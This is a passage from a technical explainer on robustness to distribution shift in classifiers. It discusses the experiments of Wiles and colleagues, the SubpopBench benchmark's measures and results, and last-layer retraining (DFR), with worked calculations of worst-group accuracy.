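| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys | Toy category | Viewing angle, or lighting for the spurious correlation | 14 of 18 angles |
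| Camelyon17 | Microscope images of tissue | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | 2 of 5 hospitals |
| iWildCam | Photographs from wildlife cameras | Animal | Camera location | Locations held out by an existing benchmark |

The experiment has less control over the last two datasets. Some animals in iWildCam never appear at some locations, so resampling cannot give every combination of animal and location an equal share. For unseen values, Wiles and colleagues used the existing benchmark's split of hospitals and locations.

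### The baseline and the choice of models

The baseline is a ResNet, with 18 layers for the four simpler datasets and 50 for Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues resampled its training data to make rare combinations more frequent, so it differs from the plain ERM discussed so far. With ten blue shapes in training, balanced resampling would draw those ten images a third of the time. The reported gains are therefore measured against a baseline that already uses resampling, and the experiment cannot show how much resampling itself contributes.

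The 19 methods fall into five families:

- five network architectures, including three sizes of ResNet
- augmentation, either by four fixed recipes (such as random crops and colour changes) or by CycleGAN
- five methods that aim at insensitivity to the attribute, including IRM, CORAL, DANN and a version of mixup
- two adaptive methods, JTT and BN-Adapt, which adjusts a network's normalisation settings for each attribute value
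- two forms of representation learning, namely pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the β-VAE, which tries to separate an image's hidden factors without labels

GroupDRO is missing, and so is last-layer retraining.

Wiles and colleagues ran each setting with five random seeds and kept the hyperparameters that gave the highest validation accuracy. According to the preprint, the validation data came from the same distribution as the training set, but in the conference version, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2022), they matched the test set. This matters because a validation set that resembles the test set contains information about the shift that a user often lacks. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam with unseen values, Wiles and colleagues tried both kinds of validation data, and the relative performance of the methods stayed similar.

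Some methods also got more tuning than others. The baseline was tuned over three learning rates, and CycleGAN over twelve combinations of settings. The extra tuning probably doesn't explain CycleGAN's results, since IRM and CORAL also had twelve combinations and gained much less.

### Which methods helped against which shift

| Shift | Most consistent gains | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN augmentation | ImageNet pretraining, crops and colour changes |
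| Attribute imbalance | ImageNet pretraining | CycleGAN, crops and colour changes, most invariance methods |
| Unseen attribute values | ImageNet pretraining, crops and colour changes | DANN, CycleGAN, other fixed augmentations |

For the first two shifts, Wiles and colleagues chart the percentage change over the baseline, averaged over datasets and seeds. For unseen values, they chart the methods' ranks from 1 to 19, which gives their order but not the size of their gains. The summaries therefore don't show whether pretraining helps more with unseen colours than with rare ones. *Distribution Shift in Practice*, a blog post about the paper, describes CycleGAN's gain under spurious correlation as strongly positive at every value of N.

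CycleGAN succeeds there because it stops colour from predicting shape. The version in this experiment can translate an image to any attribute value seen in training. It picks a value at random for each training image, and the classifier trains only on the translated images. A red heart is therefore equally likely to end up red, green or blue. Resampling also weakens the correlation, but it repeats the same few mismatched images, whereas translation turns thousands of matched hearts into new mismatched ones.

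A translator trained on correlated data could change the shape along with the colour. For example, it could learn that blue pictures contain squares and turn a red heart into a blue square still labelled "heart". The good results suggest that this didn't happen often, perhaps because part of the translator's training penalises it for losing the content of the original image.

Pretraining works differently, since it adds no images of the rare group. Wiles and colleagues presume that it helps because the network has already learned to ignore changes in size, position and colour, so ten blue shapes would be enough. A small confound is that they enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels for the pretrained network, while dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D otherwise used images of 64 by 64. Enlarging adds no detail, but it changes the input to the network's layers.

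CycleGAN ranked well on unseen attribute values, contrary to a prediction in the last section that it would fail without images of the new value. It cannot make a heart blue if it was trained without blue images, but training the classifier on the same heart in both red and green presumably teaches it to ignore colour in general.

The results gave more support to the prediction that DANN and CORAL would struggle when label frequencies differ between attribute values, as they do under a spurious correlation but not with rare or unseen colours. The invariance methods, of which DANN was the best, helped mainly with rare and unseen values, although they rarely did much better than the fixed augmentations.

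JTT didn't consistently beat the baseline, but this was a weak test of it. Its first network is supposed to fail on rare groups, and here that network trained on resampled data, which should have reduced those failures. JTT is also sensitive to the length of the first stage, which Wiles and colleagues fixed at half the training time.

An earlier comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method significantly better than well-tuned ERM across a variety of datasets. Wiles and colleagues present their results as evidence of progress since then. Most of that progress comes from pretraining and augmentation, with little from training objectives designed for robustness.

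### Where the ranking breaks down

The averages give the four laboratory or computer-generated datasets twice the combined weight of the two collected in hospitals and in the wild. Pretraining was the best method for unseen values on each of those four datasets, but not on either of the other two.

On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN worked best for unseen hospitals, and pretraining didn't help with the spurious correlation either. The pretrained features may be less useful here because microscope images of stained tissue look very little like ImageNet photographs. Random colour changes, which were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. This may be because stain colour carries information about the tissue, whereas a block's colour is unrelated to its shape.

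On iWildCam, a vision transformer and a plain four-layer network gave the best results for unseen locations. These were the largest and smallest architectures compared, with about 86 million and 3 million parameters, so model size can't explain the result. The transformer was also the hardest to train and didn't do best on any other dataset.

Results on the same dataset can depend on which attribute is the label. Wiles and colleagues repeated the dSprites test of unseen values with the roles of shape and colour reversed, so the network had to predict the colour of a shape missing from training. Every method, including the baseline, scored almost perfectly.

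The shift had the same form in both experiments, but only one of them was difficult. Networks learn colour easily, so a network trained to name colours gains little from using shape. The harm a shift does therefore depends on how easy the attribute is to learn compared with the label, as well as on the proportions of the groups.

### Label noise and dataset size

When Wiles and colleagues added wrong labels, the relative performance of the methods stayed reasonably consistent. This finding is limited to uniform noise, where every example has the same chance of a wrong label whatever its group. The noise also affected only the labels. Errors in the recorded attribute would be a separate problem for the methods that use it, such as CycleGAN and DANN.

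If a tenth of the labels are wrong, about one of the ten rare images is mislabeled, and on dSprites balanced resampling would give that single image about 3% of all draws. Comparing methods with the baseline also hides part of the damage, because wrong labels hurt the baseline as well. Its accuracy and another method's can both fall a long way while the percentage difference between them barely changes.

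Label noise should hurt JTT more than any other method in the comparison, because JTT repeats every example that its first network gets wrong. Wiles and colleagues set the number of repetitions to 20. If a tenth of the labels were wrong and the first network misclassified exactly those examples, they would make up 69% of the data in the second stage. But JTT had no consistent lead over the baseline for noise to remove. LfF and CVaR-DRO, which share JTT's weakness, were not in the comparison. The stable ranking is therefore mainly evidence about augmentation, pretraining and invariance methods, none of which gives extra weight to misclassified examples.

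Dataset size changed the ranking more. As the training set shrank, the fixed augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN remained reliable. Because the rare images made up 0.1% of the training set at every size, the change in ranking must come from the number of images. The main experiment on attribute imbalance cannot separate the effect of that number from the effect of the rare images' share. Choosing a method for a group with very few examples therefore requires knowing how many examples it has, as well as its percentage of the training set.

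### What the control buys and what it leaves out

Setting the mix by hand lets researchers trace a failure to its cause. If two training sets draw on the same images and differ only in the number of blue shapes, any difference in accuracy beyond random variation must come from that number. Varying N also shows whether a method keeps working as the rare group shrinks, which researchers can't test with a fixed dataset like Waterbirds.

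One limitation of the design is that it assumes there is no within-group shift, such as a change from small, upright blue hearts to large, tilted ones. The design does allow new attribute values, such as a new hospital in Camelyon17. But if a hospital already in the training data replaced its scanner, that would be a within-group shift, even if its images changed as much as they would between hospitals.

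The scores are also averages over the uniform test set, not worst-group accuracies. A network that classified every red and green shape correctly but only 40% of the blue ones would score 80%.

Later researchers have reused the design and filled some of its gaps. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) recreates the same three shifts one at a time, keeping every other attribute uniform, and then combines them to study shifts that occur together.

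*Spawrious* (2023) contains two types of spurious correlation that harm generalisation even when the classes are perfectly balanced among groups, where a "group" means data from one environment. For instance, a training set drawn from two sources could have equal numbers of each class in both but still show each class against its own background, a correlation that class counts alone would not reveal.

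*OOD-Chameleon* (2024) tests whether a model can learn to choose the right method for a dataset. Wiles and colleagues had concluded that nobody could choose it in advance from the dataset alone. The paper resamples annotated datasets such as CelebA to set the degree of each shift separately, and it adds class imbalance, which Wiles and colleagues had left out. The degree of spurious correlation is the share of training examples whose label and attribute agree, which would be 0.95 for Waterbirds and 0.5 for a balanced version.

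Measuring the mix of shifts may not be enough to choose a training method. *OOD-Chameleon* notes that spurious features are more available to a network for some pairs of class and attribute than for others, as the dSprites experiments with shape and colour had already suggested.

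## A benchmark of twelve real datasets and twenty algorithms

Wiles and colleagues set the mix of their training data by hand, but most people who train a model have to use the data they have, often with several kinds of shift at once. SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues released with *Change is Hard*, covers that situation. It runs 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records, estimates how much of each shift a dataset contains, and scores the models mainly by worst-group accuracy. Its algorithms include GroupDRO and last-layer retraining, which Wiles and colleagues left out.

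### Splitting a prediction into three terms

The benchmark's four types of shift come from a formula for P(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. Yang and colleagues treat an input as a combination of core features x_core, which define the label, and attributes a, which don't. On Waterbirds, x_core would be the bird's appearance and a the background. The derivation starts from Bayes' theorem:

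P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

Replacing x with the pair (x_core, a) and applying the chain rule to P(x | y) and P(x) gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The first term compares how common these core features are under label y with how common they are overall. The attribute term makes the same comparison for the attribute, among inputs with the same core features. The class term, P(y), is how common the label is. With several independent attributes, the attribute term is a product of one ratio per attribute.

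The four types of proportion shift described earlier are changes to the last two terms:

- Spurious correlation: P(a | y, x_core) is much larger than P(a | x_core) in training but equal to it in use.
- Attribute imbalance: P(a | y, x_core) is much larger for one attribute value than for another in training, but not in use.
- Class imbalance: P(y) is much larger for one label than for another in training, but not in use.
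- Unseen attribute values: P(a | y, x_core) is zero in training and above zero in use.

### When the attribute term matters

The formula is always true, but it explains less than it seems to. Suppose that the core features determine the label, as a clear view of a bird does. Anyone who knows x_core then also knows y, so adding y to the condition changes nothing:

P(a | y, x_core) = P(a | x_core)

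The attribute term is exactly 1, however closely birds and backgrounds go together in the data. The class term has no effect either, because the first term cancels it. If 23% of the birds are waterbirds, the first term for a clear picture of a waterbird is 1/0.23, or about 4.3, and if half of them are, it is 2. In both cases the product is 1. (The first term therefore changes with the class mix, although Yang and colleagues set aside changes in it on the grounds that the core features are invariant.)

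Errors can enter when the core features leave doubt. Take a bird so blurred that it could equally well be of either kind, which makes the first term 1. If the bird is on land, the Waterbirds training data put the probability that it is a waterbird at

1 × (0.050 / 0.741) × 0.232 = 0.016

Here 0.050 is the share of waterbirds that appear on land, 0.741 is the share of all birds that appear on land, and 0.232 is the share of birds that are waterbirds. For the same blur on water, the probability of a waterbird is 0.85. If all four groups were equally common in use, the correct probability would be 0.5 for both pictures.

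The network can also make errors on clear pictures if it has not learned the features that distinguish the birds. The formula holds for any description of the bird, so x_core can stand for what the network has learned about it. If that is too little to separate a grebe from a landbird, the network relies on the background, as it would if every picture were blurred. This is probably the main problem on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues got 90.5% accuracy on the worst group with a regularised GroupDRO model, so most of the pictures must be clear enough.

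The formula fits attribute imbalance badly. Yang and colleagues argue that a rare attribute value makes the attribute term smaller and so lowers the model's confidence. But if 10% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds appear on land, that term is 0.1/0.1, or 1, so the formula predicts no harm. Any harm must come from having too few land pictures to learn from, which the formula leaves out because it assumes exact probabilities.

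Unseen attribute values cause a different problem. If a background never appears in training, the attribute term is 0/0, which is undefined. If it appears but never with a particular label, the term for that label is zero, so the label has zero probability under the training distribution whenever that background is present.

### Measuring the shifts

To measure how strongly attribute and label go together, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

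2 · I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I(A; Y) is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

H(Y) = −Σ_y P(y) · log P(y)

I(A; Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A, Y)

The result is 0 when attribute and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The measure of balance is entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of possible values. It equals 1 when all values are equally common and falls as their frequencies become less equal.

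The group counts for the Waterbirds training set give H(Y) = 0.782 bits, H(A) = 0.825 and H(A, Y) = 1.068. The mutual information is therefore 0.538 bits, and its normalised value is 2 × 0.538 / 1.607, or 0.67. Label and attribute have two values each, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the normalised entropies are simply 0.78 for the classes and 0.82 for the backgrounds. (The published tables list the mutual information as 0.37 because they give it in nats, a different unit from the bits they use for entropy.)

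The last column below lists the shifts that the benchmark marks as present in each dataset.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Correlation | Attribute balance | Class balance | Shifts marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious, attribute, class |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious, class |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Spurious |
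| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Identity mentioned | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Attribute, class |
| MultiNLI | Relation of two sentences | Negation word | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray with or without findings | Race and gender | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Attribute |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without findings | Race and gender | <0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Attribute, class |
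| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or not | Hospital | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | Spurious, attribute, class |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes | Gender | <0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | Class |
| NICO++ | 60 classes of object | 6 settings, such as grass | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Attribute, class, unseen |
| ImageNetBG | 9 classes of object | Background (not recorded) | – | – | 1.00 | Unseen |
| Living17 | 17 classes of living thing | Subclass (not recorded) | – | – | 1.00 | Unseen |

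Half of the datasets have more than one shift, but Yang and colleagues classify each by its dominant type before averaging the results. An average for spurious correlation can therefore include gains from correcting class imbalance.

How a dataset is classified also depends on the choice of measure. CelebA counts as a case of spurious correlation and MultiNLI doesn't, even though negation words are a well-known misleading clue to contradiction. Normalised mutual information is 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. But negation words are so rare in MultiNLI that its figure could not exceed about 0.38, however strongly they were associated with the label. The two datasets are much closer on Cramér's V, another measure of association that the benchmark reports, with 0.31 for CelebA and 0.25 for MultiNLI.

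CXRMultisite illustrates the same problem. It combines X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. This strong correlation scores only 0.13 because pneumonia is very rare.

These measures describe only the training set, while a shift is a difference between training and use. Yang and colleagues split MIMIC-CXR and CXRMultisite at random, so the training and test sets have the same mix of groups apart from chance. The mix changes only in the scoring, which treats the worst group as if it were the whole population. The measures also leave out how easily a network can detect the attribute in the input, which mattered a great deal when Wiles and colleagues swapped shape and colour.

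### How the comparison works

The 20 algorithms include ERM, GroupDRO, CVaR-DRO, JTT, LfF, LISA, DFR, mixup, IRM and CORAL, though CORAL has no row in the results. Most of the others are methods for class imbalance, such as CRT and several ways of weighting the classes. The benchmark uses a ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text, and a small three-layer network for clinical notes. All the image networks start from ImageNet pretraining except the one for Living17, presumably because its images come from ImageNet and pretraining would expose the network to the subclasses held back for the test.

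For each algorithm, a random search tries 16 hyperparameter settings. The best setting is then run three times with different random seeds, and the benchmark reports the mean result. The comparison involved training more than 10,000 models.

Yang and colleagues repeat it with three levels of annotation:

- Attributes known in training and validation. Here the test set itself picks the best model, so the figures are a best case.
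- Attributes unknown in training but known in validation. Worst-group accuracy on the validation set picks the model.
- Attributes unknown in both. Worst-class accuracy on the validation set picks the model.

Without training annotations, a method that needs groups treats each class as a group. GroupDRO then minimises the loss on the worst class, and DFR balances the classes when it refits the last layer. The main results come from the setting with no annotations at all, so they mostly reflect these class-based versions.

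The search varies the learning rate and batch size but not the ℓ2 penalty, which GroupDRO depended on in earlier experiments. This may be why GroupDRO reaches only 78.6% on Waterbirds even with full annotations, compared with 84.6% to 90.5% for the versions that Sagawa and colleagues trained with a strong ℓ2 penalty.

### Results without annotations

The published worst-group averages over the 12 datasets are 59.9 for ERM and 64.5 for GroupDRO. DFR has the highest at 66.2, just ahead of CRT at 66.1. Four methods do worse than ERM, and LfF is the lowest at 52.9.

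These averages mix different metrics. For Living17, the summary table uses ERM's average accuracy (27.7%), while the benchmark's detailed results show 5.7% for the worst class. For MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite, ERM scores 80.4 and 50.1 in the summary table, but 24.2% and 0.0% in the detailed results. The table below uses the detailed worst-group figures throughout.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | JTT | CRT | DFR |
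|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.2 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 48.3 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
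| MIMICNotes | 24.2 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 67.3 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| Living17 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Average | 49.2 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 58.1 | 58.5 |
| Published average | 59.9 | 64.5 | 60.1 | 66.1 | 66.2 |

The order of these five methods stays the same, but DFR's lead over ERM grows from 6.3 points to 9.3. CRT raises worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes by 49 points, one of the largest gains in the benchmark, while the summary table shows a rise of 3 points.

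The gains vary widely between datasets. On CheXpert, DFR raises worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MultiNLI, no method beats ERM by more than half a percentage point, and on Living17, worst-class accuracy stays below 10% with every method. Yang and colleagues conclude that current algorithms help against spurious correlation and class imbalance, do little against attribute imbalance, and do nothing for unseen attribute values.

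I think the missing annotations explain part of this pattern. A method that falls back on balancing classes can only help where the classes are unbalanced. Scores improve a lot on CheXpert, MIMICNotes and CelebA, which have class balances of 0.47, 0.45 and 0.61. They hardly change on MultiNLI, MetaShift and MIMIC-CXR, which have balances of 0.97 or more. On ImageNetBG and Living17, where the classes are exactly equal in size, class weighting and ERM have identical scores because every weight is 1.

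With annotations, GroupDRO reaches 76.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.8% for ERM under the same best-case selection. On MIMIC-CXR it reaches 74.4%, compared with 68.9%. Yang and colleagues report only small overall gains on attribute imbalance even with annotations, but these two datasets show that known methods can help when group annotations are available.

The conclusion about unseen values is harder to dispute, since annotations cannot supply missing images. The NICO++ figures are also noisy. The dataset's 60 classes and 6 settings form up to 360 groups, with about 49 test images per group on average. The worst of 360 noisy figures will be low partly by chance, so DFR's three-point lead over ERM there is weak evidence that DFR is better.

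#### Results that need explaining

On CXRMultisite, a method that corrects only one of two shifts still fails on the worst group. ERM classifies everyone as free of pneumonia, which is right for 98.3% of patients but wrong for every patient who has it. GroupDRO, applied to classes, raises the average accuracy of the two classes from 50.0% to 90.4%, but the worst group stays at 0.0% and the average over the four groups is 50.2%. A classifier that used only the hospital would produce almost exactly these numbers, because it would be right on 90% of each class while getting two groups entirely right and the other two entirely wrong. Balancing the classes penalizes predicting that nobody has pneumonia, but it doesn't stop the network from relying on the hospital.

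Group annotations help only a little here. The best worst-group accuracy with them is 27.8%. The smallest group in the training set has 574 patients, ten times as many examples as the smallest group in Waterbirds, so the number of examples alone can't explain the low accuracy.

DFR reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds without annotations, but it benefits from an unusual validation set. DFR refits the last layer on validation data, and Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Balancing the classes in that set therefore also balances the groups. CRT also refits the last layer on balanced classes, but it uses training data, in which the background still predicts the bird, and it reaches only 76.3%. When the validation data comes from the same source as the training data, DFR's result is likely to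 be closer to CRT's.

Without attribute annotations, LISA and mixup have identical results on every dataset, including the standard deviations. LISA differs from mixup in using attributes to choose which examples to blend, so when the attributes are unknown, the benchmark most likely runs ordinary mixup under both names. Two separate hyperparameter searches would be unlikely to agree to the last digit. The results without annotations therefore can't be used to evaluate LISA. With annotations, the two methods differ, and LISA reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds compared with mixup's 78.2%.

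Too much class weighting can lower worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, full class weights lower it from 63.2% to 59.3%, while milder square-root weights raise it to 68.6%. Full weights probably make the model so likely to call comments toxic that it misjudges harmless ones that mention certain identities.

### Choosing a model without knowing the groups

Every method needs some rule for deciding when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compare rules that use only class labels with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. On six representative datasets, the average losses are:

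| Stop when the validation set shows | Worst-group accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy (the mean over classes) | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | 2.7 |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 5.1 |
| Highest overall AUROC | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 |

(F1 combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its claims that are correct. AUROC, explained below, measures how well a model ranks examples.)

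Over all 12 datasets, stopping by worst-class accuracy loses 2.4 points and stopping by overall accuracy loses 10.2. The difference again depends on class balance. On CheXpert, stopping by overall accuracy loses 30.9 points, because a model can score about 90% there by ignoring the rarer class. On MetaShift, where cats and dogs are about equally common, the two rules lose 1.9 and 1.5 points.

Worst-class accuracy is therefore a good default for people without annotations, and it is trivial to compute. It works less well when the weak group is a small part of its class. Blond men are only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so a model can do well on blond people as a whole and still fail on the men.

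The comparison between annotation levels shows how much this can matter. Yang and colleagues report that removing the validation annotations reduces performance by less than 2% on average. But on CelebA, DFR falls from 86.3% to 73.7%, GroupDRO from 78.5% to 68.3%, and JTT from 66.0% to 48.3%. JTT also falls from 64.3% to 51.0% on CivilComments. These drops reflect the choice of hyperparameters as well as the stopping point. The average is a poor guide for someone whose data resemble CelebA, and nobody can tell whether their data do without annotating at least some examples.

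### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Worst-group accuracy does not show how far to trust a given prediction, which is a question of precision:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

In the benchmark, worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class. On several datasets, Yang and colleagues find that models with higher worst-group accuracy have lower worst-case precision, which they describe as a fundamental trade-off.

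On CheXpert, the models predict the label "No Finding", which about a tenth of the X-rays have. Moving from ERM to DFR raises worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8% but lowers worst-case precision from 42.3% to 28.6%. Of every 100 X-rays that the DFR model labels "No Finding", about 71 have a finding. Average accuracy also falls from 88.6% to 79.1%, and the calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rises from 5.0 to 25.6 points.

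When a model's weaker class is also rare, raising accuracy on that class can lower the precision of predictions for it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays are clear. A model that correctly classifies 50% of the clear X-rays and 93% of the others makes 50 correct predictions of "No Finding" and 63 false ones, for a precision of 44%. A model that correctly classifies 80% of each group makes 80 correct predictions and 180 false ones, for a precision of 31%.

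The trade-off does not appear on Waterbirds, where the same move from ERM to DFR raises worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 78.3%. AUROC helps explain the difference. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it does not depend on the classification threshold. DFR raises AUROC from 91.0% to 96.8% on Waterbirds but only from 85.4% to 86.0% on CheXpert.

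So the model got better at telling the classes apart on Waterbirds, while on CheXpert it mostly shifted its decision threshold. If that is right, lowering ERM's threshold for "No Finding" might have achieved much of the CheXpert gain without retraining. Whether to shift the threshold at all depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which worst-group accuracy doesn't take into account.

### Pretraining data and later work

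The choice of starting network can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Yang and colleagues compared vision transformers pretrained with supervision on three image collections: ImageNet-1K (1.2 million images), ImageNet-21K (14 million), and SWAG (3.6 billion, from public Instagram posts). With plain ERM and no annotations, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 49.4% to 69.9% and then 82.7% as the collection grew. On CheXpert it rose from 40.4% to 47.5% and then 52.5%, still far below what class balancing achieves. Wiles and colleagues also found that pretraining helps less on medical images.

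Size alone is not enough, however. The same architecture got only 26.5% on Waterbirds when trained with CLIP to match 400 million images with their captions. On CivilComments, BERT reached 65.6% with ERM and GPT-2 only 14.7%. The comparison dates from 2023, and these are all older models.

Rudner and colleagues adopted the benchmark's taxonomy a year later but left out unseen attribute values. They describe their test datasets as combinations of the other three shifts, so their results show whether a method works on a mixture of shifts but not which of those shifts it corrects.

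Their method starts from a network trained by ERM and uses a small annotated dataset to define a prior, which acts as a penalty on the network's parameters. The penalty is the loss on that dataset after a small change to the parameters, chosen to make the loss as bad as possible, which favours solutions that don't depend on a precise fit to a few rare examples. The weight of each group is proportional to

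(n / n_g)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

where n is the size of the annotated dataset and n_g the number of its examples in group g. Even at γ = 1 this goes well beyond equal weights. If the annotated data had CelebA's training proportions of roughly 44%, 14%, 41% and 1%, blond men would get about 89% of the total.

Rudner and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network with this prior gave better worst-group accuracy than refitting only the last layer. In earlier work on DFR, fine-tuning the whole network on group-balanced data had done worse than refitting only the last layer. A possible reason is that, in the benchmark's experiments, balancing the data helped against attribute imbalance when learning the features but not when training the classifier.

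## Retraining the classifier or relearning the features

DFR refits a network's last layer on balanced held-out data. It rests on the claim that ordinary training produces adequate features, and that a network fails on rare groups because its last layer weights those features badly. If so, anyone with a trained network and a small balanced dataset can correct the failure in minutes. Refitting won't help with any kinds of shift for which the claim is false, and the training data or pretraining has to change instead.

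### What ERM features contain

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* tests the claim by training networks with ERM on four versions of Waterbirds, then scoring them on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
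| Bird and background match in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match in 95%, as usual | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On pictures without the background, the network trained on the usual mix did almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds, and so did a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background. Both could evidently recognise the birds. The last row also shows that low worst-group accuracy doesn't always mean a network relies on the background. Training on grey backgrounds cannot teach a network that water goes with waterbirds, yet the network trained that way also did badly on ordinary pictures, presumably because the scenery was unfamiliar.

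All four networks started from ImageNet pretraining, so they may have had good bird features from the start. A second experiment trained networks from scratch on a dataset called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows something harder to classify: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied on the easy digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new linear classifier, fitted to the same features on balanced data, still classified the bottom half accurately for digits and clothes. For cars and trucks, it did so only once the two halves disagreed in 1% of the network's training images.

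On the standard benchmarks, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. GroupDRO, which needs group annotations for the whole training set, scored 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, three percentage points below GroupDRO.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) attributes GroupDRO's success to learning robust features, which perform equally well in every group. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layers of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO scored 90.6% and ERM 68.8% before refitting, but afterwards ERM was slightly ahead, at 91.1% to 90%. Across six datasets, no robust training method kept a lead of more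 than one or two points over ERM. On most datasets, refitting did not improve the best GroupDRO networks, which suggests that GroupDRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer.

This is strong evidence that GroupDRO's features are no better than ERM's, but both could still be inadequate. On a dataset of satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, the study's best refitted network reached only 50.6% accuracy in the worst region, which was still a record at the time.

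Waterbirds is also a poor test of what ERM learns, because most of the useful features come from ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the classifier of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when the features had also been trained on Waterbirds. Networks that started from random weights did much worse, and the paper recommends against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

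Refitting the last layer sometimes works far less well than retraining the whole network. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet ResNet-50 classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. *Last Layer Re-Training* refitted the network's last layer on images with the texture removed, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. The original features held some information about shape, but apparently much less than a network can learn.

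### Balancing the two parts separately

To compare the features with the classifier, Yang and colleagues trained each with ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or reweighting. They averaged the results over the datasets assigned to each type of shift. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Type of shift | Classifier balanced | Features balanced |
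|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A short calculation shows why the classifier matters so much for two of the shifts. Let y = 1 stand for a waterbird, y = 0 for a landbird, b for the bird's appearance and a for the background. If b and a are independent within each class, the log-odds of a waterbird are

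log [P(b | 1) / P(b | 0)] + log [P(a | 1) / P(a | 0)] + log [P(1) / P(0)]

In the Waterbirds training set, water backgrounds are 19 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. The second term is therefore +2.9 for a picture on water and −2.9 for one on land. The third is −1.2, because landbirds are more common. If all four groups were equally common where the classifier is used, both terms should be zero. A linear last layer can correct the second term by ignoring the features that describe the background, and the third by changing its constant. The first term, which depends on recognising the bird, stays the same.

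Under attribute imbalance, the second term is already zero, so the classifier has nothing to correct. Sampling the few pictures of birds on land more often while the network learns the features might improve its estimate of the first term.

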